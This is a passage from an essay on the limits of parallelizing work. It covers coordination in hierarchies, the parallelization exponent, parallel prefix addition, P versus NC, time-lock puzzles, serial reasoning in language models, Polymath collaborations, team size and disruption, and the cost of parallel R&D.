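If the 1,000-hour job goes to 100 workers under ten managers, with one head above them, the 111 people could form 6,105 pairs, but only 110 of those pair a person with a direct boss. If every pair had to spend 2.5 hours coordinating, the job would take 284 hours. With the hierarchy, the head briefs ten managers in 25 hours, each manager briefs ten workers in another 25, and each worker then does 10 hours of work. The total is 60 hours, even if each level waits for the one above to finish all its briefings. The best team without a hierarchy needed 97.5 hours. If the job contains a 100-hour chain of tasks that must be done in order, it still takes at least 100 hours, but the limit is then the chain rather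 than coordination.

A tree is also a much faster way to hand out work. Leiserson compares two ways to start many small tasks on a computer. If one processor hands out 1,024 tasks one at a time, the last task waits for 1,024 handovers. If each processor that receives a batch passes half of it on, every task has a processor after ten rounds.

Hierarchy also has drawbacks. Eleven of the 111 people do none of the 1,000 hours of work. The example also assumes that workers under different managers never need each other. When they do, a message has to go up to the head and back down, which takes four handovers. Each handover can delay the message or lose detail. If ten links in the 100-hour chain cross from one manager's team to another's, and each handover takes an hour, the chain grows to 140 hours. A hierarchy can therefore reduce coordination overhead while increasing serial depth.

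Modular design, as Parnas proposed it, reduces the need for such messages. But somebody has to design the interfaces before the others can start, which lengthens the chain, and if the boundaries are wrong, the teams have to redo some of their work. To keep overhead near 10 percent, a piece of work should take about ten times as long as handing it over, according to a rule of thumb from Leiserson's lecture. Larger pieces mean less effort spent on handovers, but each takes one worker longer, so the chain gets longer.

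*Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (2015), a blog post for leaders of fast-growing companies, recommends delegating and involving as few people as possible in each decision. Following that advice reduces the number of pairs of people in the formula without changing how much each pair slows the work.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists who model research rarely know the chain of steps or how long each conversation takes, so they usually summarize the combined effect in one number, the parallelization exponent λ. N workers advance a project as fast as one worker at N^λ times normal speed. A thousand people therefore progress as fast as one person working at a thousand times normal speed if λ is 1, but no faster than one person at normal speed if λ is 0.

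| λ | Speed of 1,000 workers, compared with one | Gain from doubling the workforce | Workers needed to go 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 times | 32% | 100,000 |
| 0.55 | 45 times | 46% | about 4,300 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 100% | 100 |

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of technological progress as proportional to research output raised to the power λ, where λ is above 0 and at most 1. He calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 for research in general, a value from earlier work by economists. At that value, 1,000 researchers would be worth one researcher working about 178 times as fast.

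The open-source results imply exponents of the same kind. Adding 1 to Gote and colleagues' exponents for output per person gives exponents of 0.48 to 0.80 for total output. These would be values of λ if the amount of code measured progress, but it does so only roughly.

A single exponent may not hold at every size. If λ is 0.4 between 100 and 1,000 researchers, ten times as many people work 2.5 times as fast, which is easy to believe. But if λ is 0.4 all the way down to one person, 1,000 researchers work only 16 times as fast as one, which is much harder to believe. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post, allows for this by using a lower exponent at larger sizes. Its exponents are guesses of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With these values, the company speeds up about threefold in each step, although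 the staff grows fivefold in the first and fiftyfold in the second.

Extrapolating upward can produce much larger errors. In the job with 10 percent serial work, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, so λ is 0.72. Someone who measured only that far would predict that 1,000 workers are about 146 times as fast as one. They are actually 9.9 times as fast, because λ is only 0.24 between 10 and 100 workers and 0.03 between 100 and 1,000.

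The prediction fails because a power law has no ceiling. As long as λ is above zero, N^λ exceeds any given speedup if N is large enough. But if 100 hours of a 1,000-hour job must be done in sequence, the speedup can never exceed ten. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this objection to the standard growth models, in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He imagines a robot factory that brings in more and more engineers to raise its productivity. Its productivity won't double within ten minutes, however many engineers come, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

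Trammell thinks better tools could raise the ceiling. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers run many of those tests at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the factory much faster. He calls such tools "parallelization technology". Developing them is also a research problem, with its own sequential steps and coordination overhead.

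## Are some problems impossible to split up?

A group can add a long list of numbers faster by working in pairs. Adding just two long numbers can also be sped up, though the method children learn makes that look impossible. A child adds the two rightmost digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and only then knows what the next column comes to. The first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question, as in 99,999 + 1, but the fast adding circuits in computers don't wait for a carry to travel from one end of the number to the other.

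### Carrying in parallel

Suppose four workers add 4,728 and 3,275, each taking one column. Each worker knows how their column will respond to a carry before one arrives. If its two digits add up to 10 or more, the column always sends a carry to the left. If they add up to 8 or less, it never does. If they add up to 9, it sends a carry only if it receives one.

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
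|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 3 | 7 + 2 | 2 + 7 | 8 + 5 |
| Sum before carrying | 7 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Effect on a carry | stops it | passes it on | passes it on | creates one |
| Carry that arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit in the answer | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two neighbors can merge their findings. The pair behaves like its left column, unless that column passes on any carry it receives, in which case the pair behaves like its right column. Here the tens and ones together create a carry. The same rule merges pairs into fours and fours into eights. Suppose every worker merges with a block on the right that doubles in length each round. After about log₂ n rounds, all n workers know whether a carry will reach them and can write down their digits at the same time. For 1,024-digit numbers, that takes ten rounds of merging instead of working through 1,024 columns one after another.

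Engineers call this carry-lookahead, and the general method is parallel prefix. Charles Babbage was designing mechanisms to anticipate carries in the nineteenth century. The method shortens the chain by doing more work in total. With 1,024 digits, the version described here needs about 9,000 merges. Other versions need only about 2,000 but take nearly twice as many rounds.

Splitting up the addition works because only two things can arrive from the right, a carry or no carry, so each worker can prepare for both. Someone waiting for the answers to ten yes-or-no questions might have to prepare for 1,024 cases. Still, the example shows that a job isn't necessarily serial just because everyone does it serially. To prove that a problem can't be split up, a mathematician has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

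### Problems with no known parallel method

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with n, the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. This is the usual definition of "efficiently solvable". NC contains the problems that can be solved in at most some fixed power of log n steps, using a number of processors that is at most some fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, log₂ n is about 20, so a method that takes (log₂ n)² steps would need about 400.

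Everything in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. It is less clear whether everything in P is in NC. The circuit value problem is the standard candidate for a problem in P but not in NC. The task is to work out whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs 0 or 1, given the value of each input wire. One worker can do this easily by evaluating each gate after the gates that feed into it, but in a deep circuit this is a long chain of steps. Preparing for every possible input no longer helps much, because a gate far down the circuit may depend on many earlier results.

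The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation is possible because computers are made of gates, so a programmer can write out any polynomial-time calculation as a circuit of polynomial size. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. Many other problems are also P-complete, and nobody has found a fast parallel method for any of them.

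Reusing results seems to be what makes a circuit hard to split up. If each gate feeds only one other gate, the circuit has the same shape as an arithmetic expression, and a counterpart of Brent's 1974 theorem about expressions shows that it can be evaluated in about log n rounds. Nobody knows how to evaluate a circuit that quickly when its gates share each other's results.

Even a P-complete problem can occupy many workers at once. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Predicting a cell many rows later is P-complete, so experts call it inherently serial, but all the cells in a row can change at once. With 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells, one worker would need a million rounds of updates, while 1,000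 workers would need only 1,000. If P and NC differ, no method can reduce the number of rounds to a fixed power of the logarithm of the grid's size as the grid grows.

### Is P ≠ NC still unproved?

The conjecture P ≠ NC says that some efficiently solvable problems can't be sped up this much. AI models settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one, at least by early December. It does not appear in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the theorist Lance Fortnow's website that lists results from an internal OpenAI model as of October 7. One of those results, which Aaronson (2026) picked out as especially interesting in *The Mathocalypse*, is that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. That result doesn't help settle whether P ≠ NC, because theorists already knew that such computations were in NC.

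A later result is closer to the subject. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found, in an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices, the first proof that a non-trivial problem needs Boolean circuits whose size grows faster than the input. The problem is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. But circuit size corresponds to total work, and this problem is easy to do in parallel, since a large enough group could compare every pair of items at once. To prove P ≠ NC, someone would have to show that a problem in P has no shallow circuits of polynomial size. Even a proof of the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, but not that any problem in P is hard to parallelize.

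Most theorists believe P ≠ NC, and Liu and colleagues assume an equivalent statement. The events of 2026 are a reason to hold such beliefs less firmly. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve and which many other hardness results had assumed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, then raised it to 96 when the two companies proved a related conjecture. That is a small change, and P ≠ NC still seems likely. But a parallel method that disproved it would be hardly more surprising than some of the algorithms that AI found that year.

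### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

Cryptographers have tried to build problems that are as serial as possible. In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a chosen number of steps in a row. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeats these steps on the result, for t squarings in all. The final number unlocks the message. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest 2019), a set of slides about the best-known example, introduces the idea with the question "Can two women have a baby in 4.5 months?", a version of Brooks's pregnancy comparison.

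Each number in the sequence is the remainder when the square of the previous number is divided by n. With n = 253, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81. A second computer can't start halfway through, because nobody knows the halfway number until somebody has done the first half. A real n has hundreds of digits, so guessing the halfway number is hopeless.

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened after 35 years or when somebody solved Rivest's puzzle, LCS35. Rivest set t, the number of squarings needed to solve it, at about 80 trillion. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he recalled assuming that a computer would do 94.6 billion squarings in the first year. At that speed, the puzzle would have taken almost 850 years, but he expected computers to get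 faster and used the semiconductor industry's forecasts to choose t.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on April 15, 2019, 15 years early. He ran an ordinary Intel desktop processor for three years and three months, averaging roughly 780,000 squarings a second. Rivest had assumed about 3,000 a second for the first year. A second team finished on May 10 after two months of computing. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, that team used a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. Rivest commented that nobody had avoided the 80 trillion squarings, but that each had become much faster than he predicted.

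Both solutions came from doing the squarings faster in sequence. A thousand more desktop computers running the same calculation would not have helped Fabrot finish any sooner. Parallel hardware can speed up a single squaring, because multiplying long numbers involves many small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, but each squaring still has to wait for the one before it.

Rivest made n by multiplying two large secret primes, p and q, and anyone who knows them can skip nearly all the squarings. After t squarings, the solver has the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat in a cycle whose length divides (p − 1)(q − 1), so the exponent 2^t can be replaced by its own remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). In the small example, 253 is 11 × 23, and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 220. Ten squarings give 2^1,024, but 1,024 leaves a remainder of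 144 when divided by 220, so 2^144 gives the same answer, which is 71. This saves almost no work with ten squarings, but it replaces 80 trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Rivest used the shortcut to create the puzzle without doing 35 years of squaring.

Anyone who could factor n would have the same shortcut. In a late November blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was "virtually certain" that AI labs had important unpublished results in cryptography, but much less sure what they were. No one has proved that factoring is the only way around the squarings either, so this problem could have a parallel shortcut even if P ≠ NC. A puzzle that takes one person years may take its author less than a second, so the serial depth of a job depends on what the people doing it know.

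### How many steps a language model can take

Language models make the distinction between serial and parallel work unusually easy to study, because researchers can control both. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models are transformers, which produce each token by processing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, the computer can process every position in the text at once, but each layer needs the output of the one below. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 layers of sequential processing before it produces the next token, however many gates the question involves.

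Theorists have proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if they answer without writing out intermediate steps. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when gates can also output the majority value of their inputs. TC⁰ lies inside NC, so if P ≠ NC, no such transformer can evaluate circuits of every size this way, however wide its layers are.

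Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning give a 60-layer model up to 60,000 layers of sequential processing. A transformer can in principle carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if the length of its chain can grow as a power of the input size. Liu and colleagues also proved that repeated steps don't have the same effect in diffusion models, which produce an output by gradually removing noise. If the underlying network is in TC⁰, a well-trained diffusion model with an output of fixed size can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with unlimited steps. Counting steps can therefore overstate how much serial work a system does.

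"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" proposes that progress on many important problems, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical reasoning, will require more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. One piece of evidence comes from a task with a simulated humanoid robot, where a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096. Doubling the depth therefore helped more than multiplying the width by sixteen.

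The argument is weaker for mathematics. Liu and colleagues point out that school word problems have the same structure as arithmetic circuits, whose evaluation is P-complete. This is true of word problems of unlimited length, because P-completeness describes what happens as problems grow. Real school problems have only a few steps, so we have to look at experiments to see whether they can be split up.

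### One long chain or many short ones

The simplest way to use many copies of a model on one question is to let each answer separately and take the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and each copy is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a vote among 25 copies is right about 85 percent of the time. If each copy is right half the time, the vote is no better than a coin toss, however many copies vote. Voting therefore helps only if each copy thinks long enough to do better than chance.

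In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a task that shows this. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks, and must work out which of two targets is in the same network as a given starting point. They proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that one chain of polynomial length can always solve the task, while a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing. The vote fails because the fixed-length chains are shallow calculations, and counting their answers adds only a little depth.

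Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer models to find routes through networks containing a series of junctions, with short routes, long routes and dead ends. The models learned from different kinds of written solution. On networks of depth five, a model trained to write out a complete search, including its wrong turns, found a valid route every time. A model trained to write only a route from start to finish succeeded 11 percent of the time, and one trained to write only the shortest route never succeeded.

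The short-chain models were in effect guessing at each junction. The chance of guessing the whole shortest route is about 1 in 48 at depth three and 1 in 768 at depth five. A group would need about 33 attempts at depth three, and more than 500 at depth five, to have an even chance of at least one success. Each additional level of depth quadruples the number of short chains needed but adds only one section of the network to the long search.

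Three larger models, each with about 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern on a simpler network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens each before their accuracy rose much above chance, and voting helped only after that. Once the chains were long enough, making them longer helped less and less, and adding more chains became the better use of computing power.

This task can be divided among workers who communicate. They could first find which points are two connections apart, then use those results to find which are four apart, then eight, and so on, much as the adding circuit merges its columns. With enough workers, this takes about log n rounds. The copies in the experiment failed because they could not build on each other's partial results. The experiment is good evidence that voting is a poor substitute for a chain, but it provides little evidence about teams of agents that exchange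 results.

Longer chains of reasoning often do better on ordinary mathematics questions too. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of problems, ranging up to competition level, in which one longer chain consistently did better than a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, other researchers found that the gains from voting leveled off, while longer reasoning kept improving accuracy until the model ran out of room for more text.

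Methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ in computation and waiting time. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the chain's length. One chain of 10,000 tokens needs about ten times as many comparisons as ten chains of 1,000. The ten short chains can also run at once and finish in about a tenth of the time. For someone in a hurry, a vote among the short chains may be the better choice, even if it is slightly less accurate.

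Other experiments found that longer reasoning was associated with worse answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several chains of reasoning for each question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was more accurate than a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the longest chain lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Harder questions can't explain the difference, because the comparisons were between chains for the same question.

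But this doesn't show that cutting the long chains short would have improved the models' answers. A chain may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to recover from it. The result does suggest that it's useful to start several copies in parallel and take the answer of the first to finish, which saves time without dividing the chain.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested one reasoning model on hard competition problems and found that, for several of them, accuracy rose with the length of the model's chain of reasoning, peaked and then fell. A survey, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), describes this as a general pattern, in which errors accumulate once a chain exceeds what the model can handle. For example, if each step were right 99 percent of the time and no mistake were ever corrected, a chain of 100 steps would be entirely right only 37 percent of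 the time.

These findings are fairly consistent with each other. A problem seems to need some minimum amount of sequential reasoning, and below that minimum, running extra copies of a model is nearly useless. Above it, more copies help, while making the chain of reasoning even longer may hurt. Both the minimum and the length at which performance peaks depend on the model as well as the problem. The experiments mostly used models from early 2025, so their token counts probably don't apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

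### From circuits to people

P-completeness doesn't prove that human thinking can't be divided. The theorems concern exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem as it grows without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that arise in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. An operating system is a single case of fixed size, and its designers don't have to find one predetermined answer. If one design requires a long chain of decisions, they can choose another or drop the feature that caused the trouble.

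People can also split up sequential work by guessing the intermediate results. Suppose somebody claims to have solved a time-lock puzzle and supplies 1,000 evenly spaced numbers from the sequence. A thousand computers could check one section each and verify the whole calculation in about a thousandth of the time it took to produce. With good enough guesses at those numbers, a group could do the original calculation the same way. Guessing is hopeless for squarings, but engineers do it all the time when they agree on an interface and build both sides of it at once. The time saved depends on how often the guesses are wrong. If a plan relies on five independent guesses that are each right 80 percent of the time, all five will be right only about a third of the time, and otherwise the team will have to redo some of the work.

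Some problems are hard mainly because there are many possibilities to search, though each is quick to check. A thousand people can search nearly a thousand times as fast as one if they look in different places. Liu and colleagues accept that for such problems, the amount of computation matters more than its order. Much of mathematics and drug discovery is probably partly like this, although choosing where to search may depend on what earlier searches found.

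A chain of steps that a machine could provably do in parallel may still be hard to divide among people, though. Parallel prefix works because each worker can summarize a column, or a block of a thousand columns, in one of three ways: it creates a carry, stops one or passes it on. Someone who has spent a month on a difficult design may have no such summary to give if colleagues need most of what that person has learned before they can continue.

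## How much of human research and design has to be done in sequence?

To calculate the longest chain of dependent steps in a job, you have to list its steps, and researchers rarely know the steps until they have taken them. A mathematician who could list every step of a proof in advance, for example, would already have most of the proof. The evidence about how much intellectual work must be done in sequence is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from attempts to divide hard problems among many people and from what it has cost to finish projects sooner.

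At least four things can force people to work in sequence:

- One result determines the next question. Chemists can't test how a new compound behaves until somebody has made it.
- Somebody has to build up an understanding. A person may need weeks with a problem before having a useful idea about it.
- Experiments take time. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however many doctors run it.
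- The right way to divide the work becomes clear only after people have done part of it.

Extra staff can run several trials at the same time, but they can't shorten any one of them. They can share the work of understanding a problem only if people can pass on what they have learned.

### Ten minutes each

*Factored Cognition* describes the broader aim of Ought, a research organization, as solving difficult problems with small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture". Ought tested this approach with programmers in late 2018. In the experiment, described in *Solving math problems by relay* by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. The relay ended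 when a player found the right answer.

The organizers estimated that one of these programmers would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. If the organizers were right, people working alone could have solved at least 32 in that time. But this comparison understates what the players achieved, because they were spread thinly across the problems and it leaves out their progress on unfinished ones. There was no control group, and Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays were probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

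How the relays failed is more informative. In the longest, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because finding it meant understanding a complicated problem and other people's code in ten minutes. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn just to read. The same player made the most progress on self-contained tasks, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

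If catching up takes eight minutes of each ten-minute turn, a problem that needs an hour of useful work takes 30 players and five hours. If catching up takes all ten minutes, the players will never finish, however many there are. In a two-hour turn, eight minutes of catching up would hardly matter. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against cutting this kind of thinking into ten-minute pieces, but weak evidence about colleagues who hand over work every few weeks.

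The relay players also worked one at a time, so the experiment could not show whether more people would finish sooner. Ought (2020) later divided work into a tree, with participants judging separate steps of arguments about movie reviews. Participants could not tell true claims from false ones without the supporting arguments, but did better than chance when they judged the arguments step by step. But their judgments varied so much that the outcome depended on how the researchers combined them. These participants had an easier job than the programmers, since the arguments they checked were already divided into steps.

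### A proof in the comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve "a problem that does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* recounts. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a version of tic-tac-toe on a board with many dimensions. If the board has enough dimensions, a player who fills any fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

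The project, now called Polymath1, began on February 1. Readers looked for a proof on Gowers's blog while a parallel discussion on Terence Tao's blog worked on small cases. According to the Mathematical Association of America (2009), more than two dozen people posted 800 substantive comments totaling 170,000 words over several weeks. Gowers announced a solution within six weeks.

The number of people who solved the Polymath Project's problem depends on what counts as a contribution. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped organize the project, counted 23 people who made notable contributions, while Scientific American counted "just six people", all professional mathematicians. *The Polymath Project* (2011), Cranshaw and Kittur's study of the project's comments, found that a small share of participants wrote most of the comments, although some people who posted only a few times also influenced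 the proof.

Six weeks is fast for a new proof of a hard theorem, but nobody knows how long Gowers or Tao would have taken alone. Newcomers to the project also had a lot to catch up on. Reading 170,000 words takes more than 11 hours at 250 words a minute, and mathematics takes much longer to read than ordinary prose. Nielsen argued in *On scaling up the Polymath project* that a conversation is hard to scale to many more people. He also thought the group stayed small partly because its quick success left little time for others to join.

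Later Polymath projects had mixed results. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan et al., 2016) compared them with "mini-polymaths", in which similar groups worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every mini-polymath solved its problem. In the research projects, fewer people contributed a larger share of the discussion. This may be because research requires an understanding that few people have time to build up, or because casual participants drift away from longer projects. Polymath's rules also encouraged people to post small ideas quickly instead of thinking alone first, so it may not have been a fair test of problems that need long reflection.

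Polymath5 is an example of a project that had to wait for someone else's result. It simplified the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of +1s and −1s, but did not solve it. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet* credits the project with contributing to Tao's 2015 proof. That proof also relied on work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł that did not exist when Polymath5 was most active.

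### Do small teams have newer ideas?

If new ideas depend on an understanding that one or two people build up, small teams might be better than large ones at producing them. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans looked for this difference in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

To score a paper, they sorted later papers into those that cite it but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only its references (k). The disruption score is

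D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A disruption score of 1 means that later researchers cite the paper without citing its predecessors, as if it had replaced them. A score of −1 means that they always cite it together with earlier work, which suggests that it developed existing ideas. Of papers with one author, 8.6 percent were among the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of papers with ten authors, though ten-author papers were more likely to be highly cited. The pattern persisted when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes.

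However, the length of a paper's reference list can change its score. If i is 60, j is 20 and k is 120, the score is 0.2. Also citing a famous paper that 800 others cite would lower the score to 0.04 without changing the discovery. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and teams also grew over that period. After adjusting for this in 7.8 million articles, they found a tiny effect of team size, which turned positive at eight authors. But they counted only citations from the first five years, and Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, argue that short windows understate how disruptive small teams are.

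Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of an analysis of team size and disruptiveness and found a statistically significant advantage for small teams in 69 percent of them. Of the 60 versions they considered most defensible, 58 favored small teams and none significantly favored large ones. But on average, papers with two and seven authors differed by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation, a sixth of the gap between a highly disruptive author and a typical one.

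The dispute resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors, and disruption scores then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Larger teams scored higher on this measure too, and it was much better than the old one at identifying prize-winning papers.

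Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new score labels almost everything important as disruptive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old measure, 106 had positive scores on the new one. An obscure reference has too few citations to offset those of a famous paper, so averaging over many obscure references raises the famous paper's score. They also showed that the old measure identified Nobel papers better when they ignored the sign of its scores, so a score's ability to pick out prize winners is poor evidence that it measures disruption.

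This is a strong objection to the new score, but it does not make the original effect larger. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams more often produced strongly developmental work, but this does not show that small teams produce more disruptive work. Leibel and Bornmann's estimate of a small advantage for small teams still seems the most reasonable, though it does not measure how long either kind of team took.

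### Paying to finish sooner

Economists have studied how much it costs to finish research sooner. Researchers can save time by trying several approaches at once instead of waiting for each to fail. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analyzed projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Under a variety of assumptions, each further reduction in expected time raised the expected cost by more than the last.

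Suppose each approach takes a year, costs $1 million and has an independent 10 percent chance of working. The team tries the same number of approaches each year until at least one succeeds.

| Approaches tried at once | Expected time (years) | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 1.005 | 50.3 |

Trying ten at once instead of one saves more than eight years and costs about 50% more. Going from 20 to 50 more than doubles the cost and saves about seven weeks. However much the team spends, it can't finish in less than a year, because one attempt takes a year.

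The table assumes that the team learns nothing from a failure about what to try next. If the team does learn, working in sequence has an advantage that the table leaves out. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2007) found that mixing parallel and sequential trials was more profitable, although going beyond two rounds added little in Scherer's model.

Parallel research is much cheaper if people can recognize the bad approaches early. Suppose a prototype costs $1 million and full development costs another $50 million. Building ten prototypes and developing the best one costs $60 million, while developing all ten costs $510 million. In a 1959 RAND Corporation study, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson therefore recommended parallel development when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.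 In pure research, early results may be harder to judge. When Kloumann and colleagues asked graduate students to pick out the comments that Polymath participants had marked as highlights, the students did about as well as a simple computer program.

In 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to choose among several ways to obtain the material for a bomb before they could tell which would work. They could separate the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium with magnets, by forcing a gas through porous barriers, or in centrifuges, or they could make plutonium in reactors. They soon dropped the centrifuges but built plants for the other three methods, and in 1944 they added a fourth plant, which separated uranium by heat. The gas plant cost about $510 million, the magnetic plant $480 million and the reactor site $390 million, out of roughly $2 billion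 for the whole project.

Less of this was wasted than the simple model predicts. None of the uranium plants could produce enough bomb material in time on its own, so in 1945 engineers ran them in sequence, passing partly enriched uranium from one to the next. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and the reactors supplied the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Even with several routes and an almost unlimited budget, the project took nearly three years from the army's takeover to the first test.

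For more ordinary projects, economists estimate the elasticity of cost with respect to time, the percentage by which cost rises when a project finishes 1 percent sooner. If people and months were interchangeable, this elasticity would be zero. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied this trade-off in 29 product innovations. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a later study of 20 factories that used American technology abroad, found higher elasticities for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet commercialized. This fits the idea that new work is harder to speed up with money, though building a factory differs from doing research.

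We can convert these elasticities into the parallelization exponent λ. With N workers, a project takes N^(−λ) times as long as with one and costs N^(1 − λ) times as much in wages, so the elasticity is (1 − λ)/λ. If λ is 3/4, finishing 1 percent sooner costs about a third of a percent more, and if λ is 1/2, it costs 1 percent more. The conversion assumes that wages are the only cost and that adding people is the only way the project finishes sooner.

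### Stepping on toes

Nelson's planners duplicate effort on purpose when they fund two approaches to the same goal. Researchers also duplicate effort by accident because they don't know what others are trying. This "stepping on toes" is one of the losses that λ reflects.

If a field has 100 promising approaches and each researcher picks one at random without telling anyone, 10 researchers will try about 9.6 different approaches on average, and 100 will try about 63. A thousand will almost certainly try all 100, so the last 900 researchers add only about 37. The implied λ falls from 0.82 between 10 and 100 researchers to 0.20 between 100 and 1,000. With perfect coordination, the first 100 researchers would have covered every approach.

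Researchers talk to each other, which reduces duplication, but they also pursue the same fashionable topics. Wu and colleagues found that small teams more often use older and less popular ideas, while larger teams tend to build on recent and popular work. If every large team does this, they are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

It can be hard to judge how much of an experiment repeats earlier work, and so how much effort was wasted. In 1995 one group produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from rubidium atoms, and others soon did so with sodium and lithium. Although the sodium group followed the rubidium group, Lin and colleagues note that its condensate was more than a hundred times larger and helped establish the field, and the work shared in the 2001 Nobel Prize.

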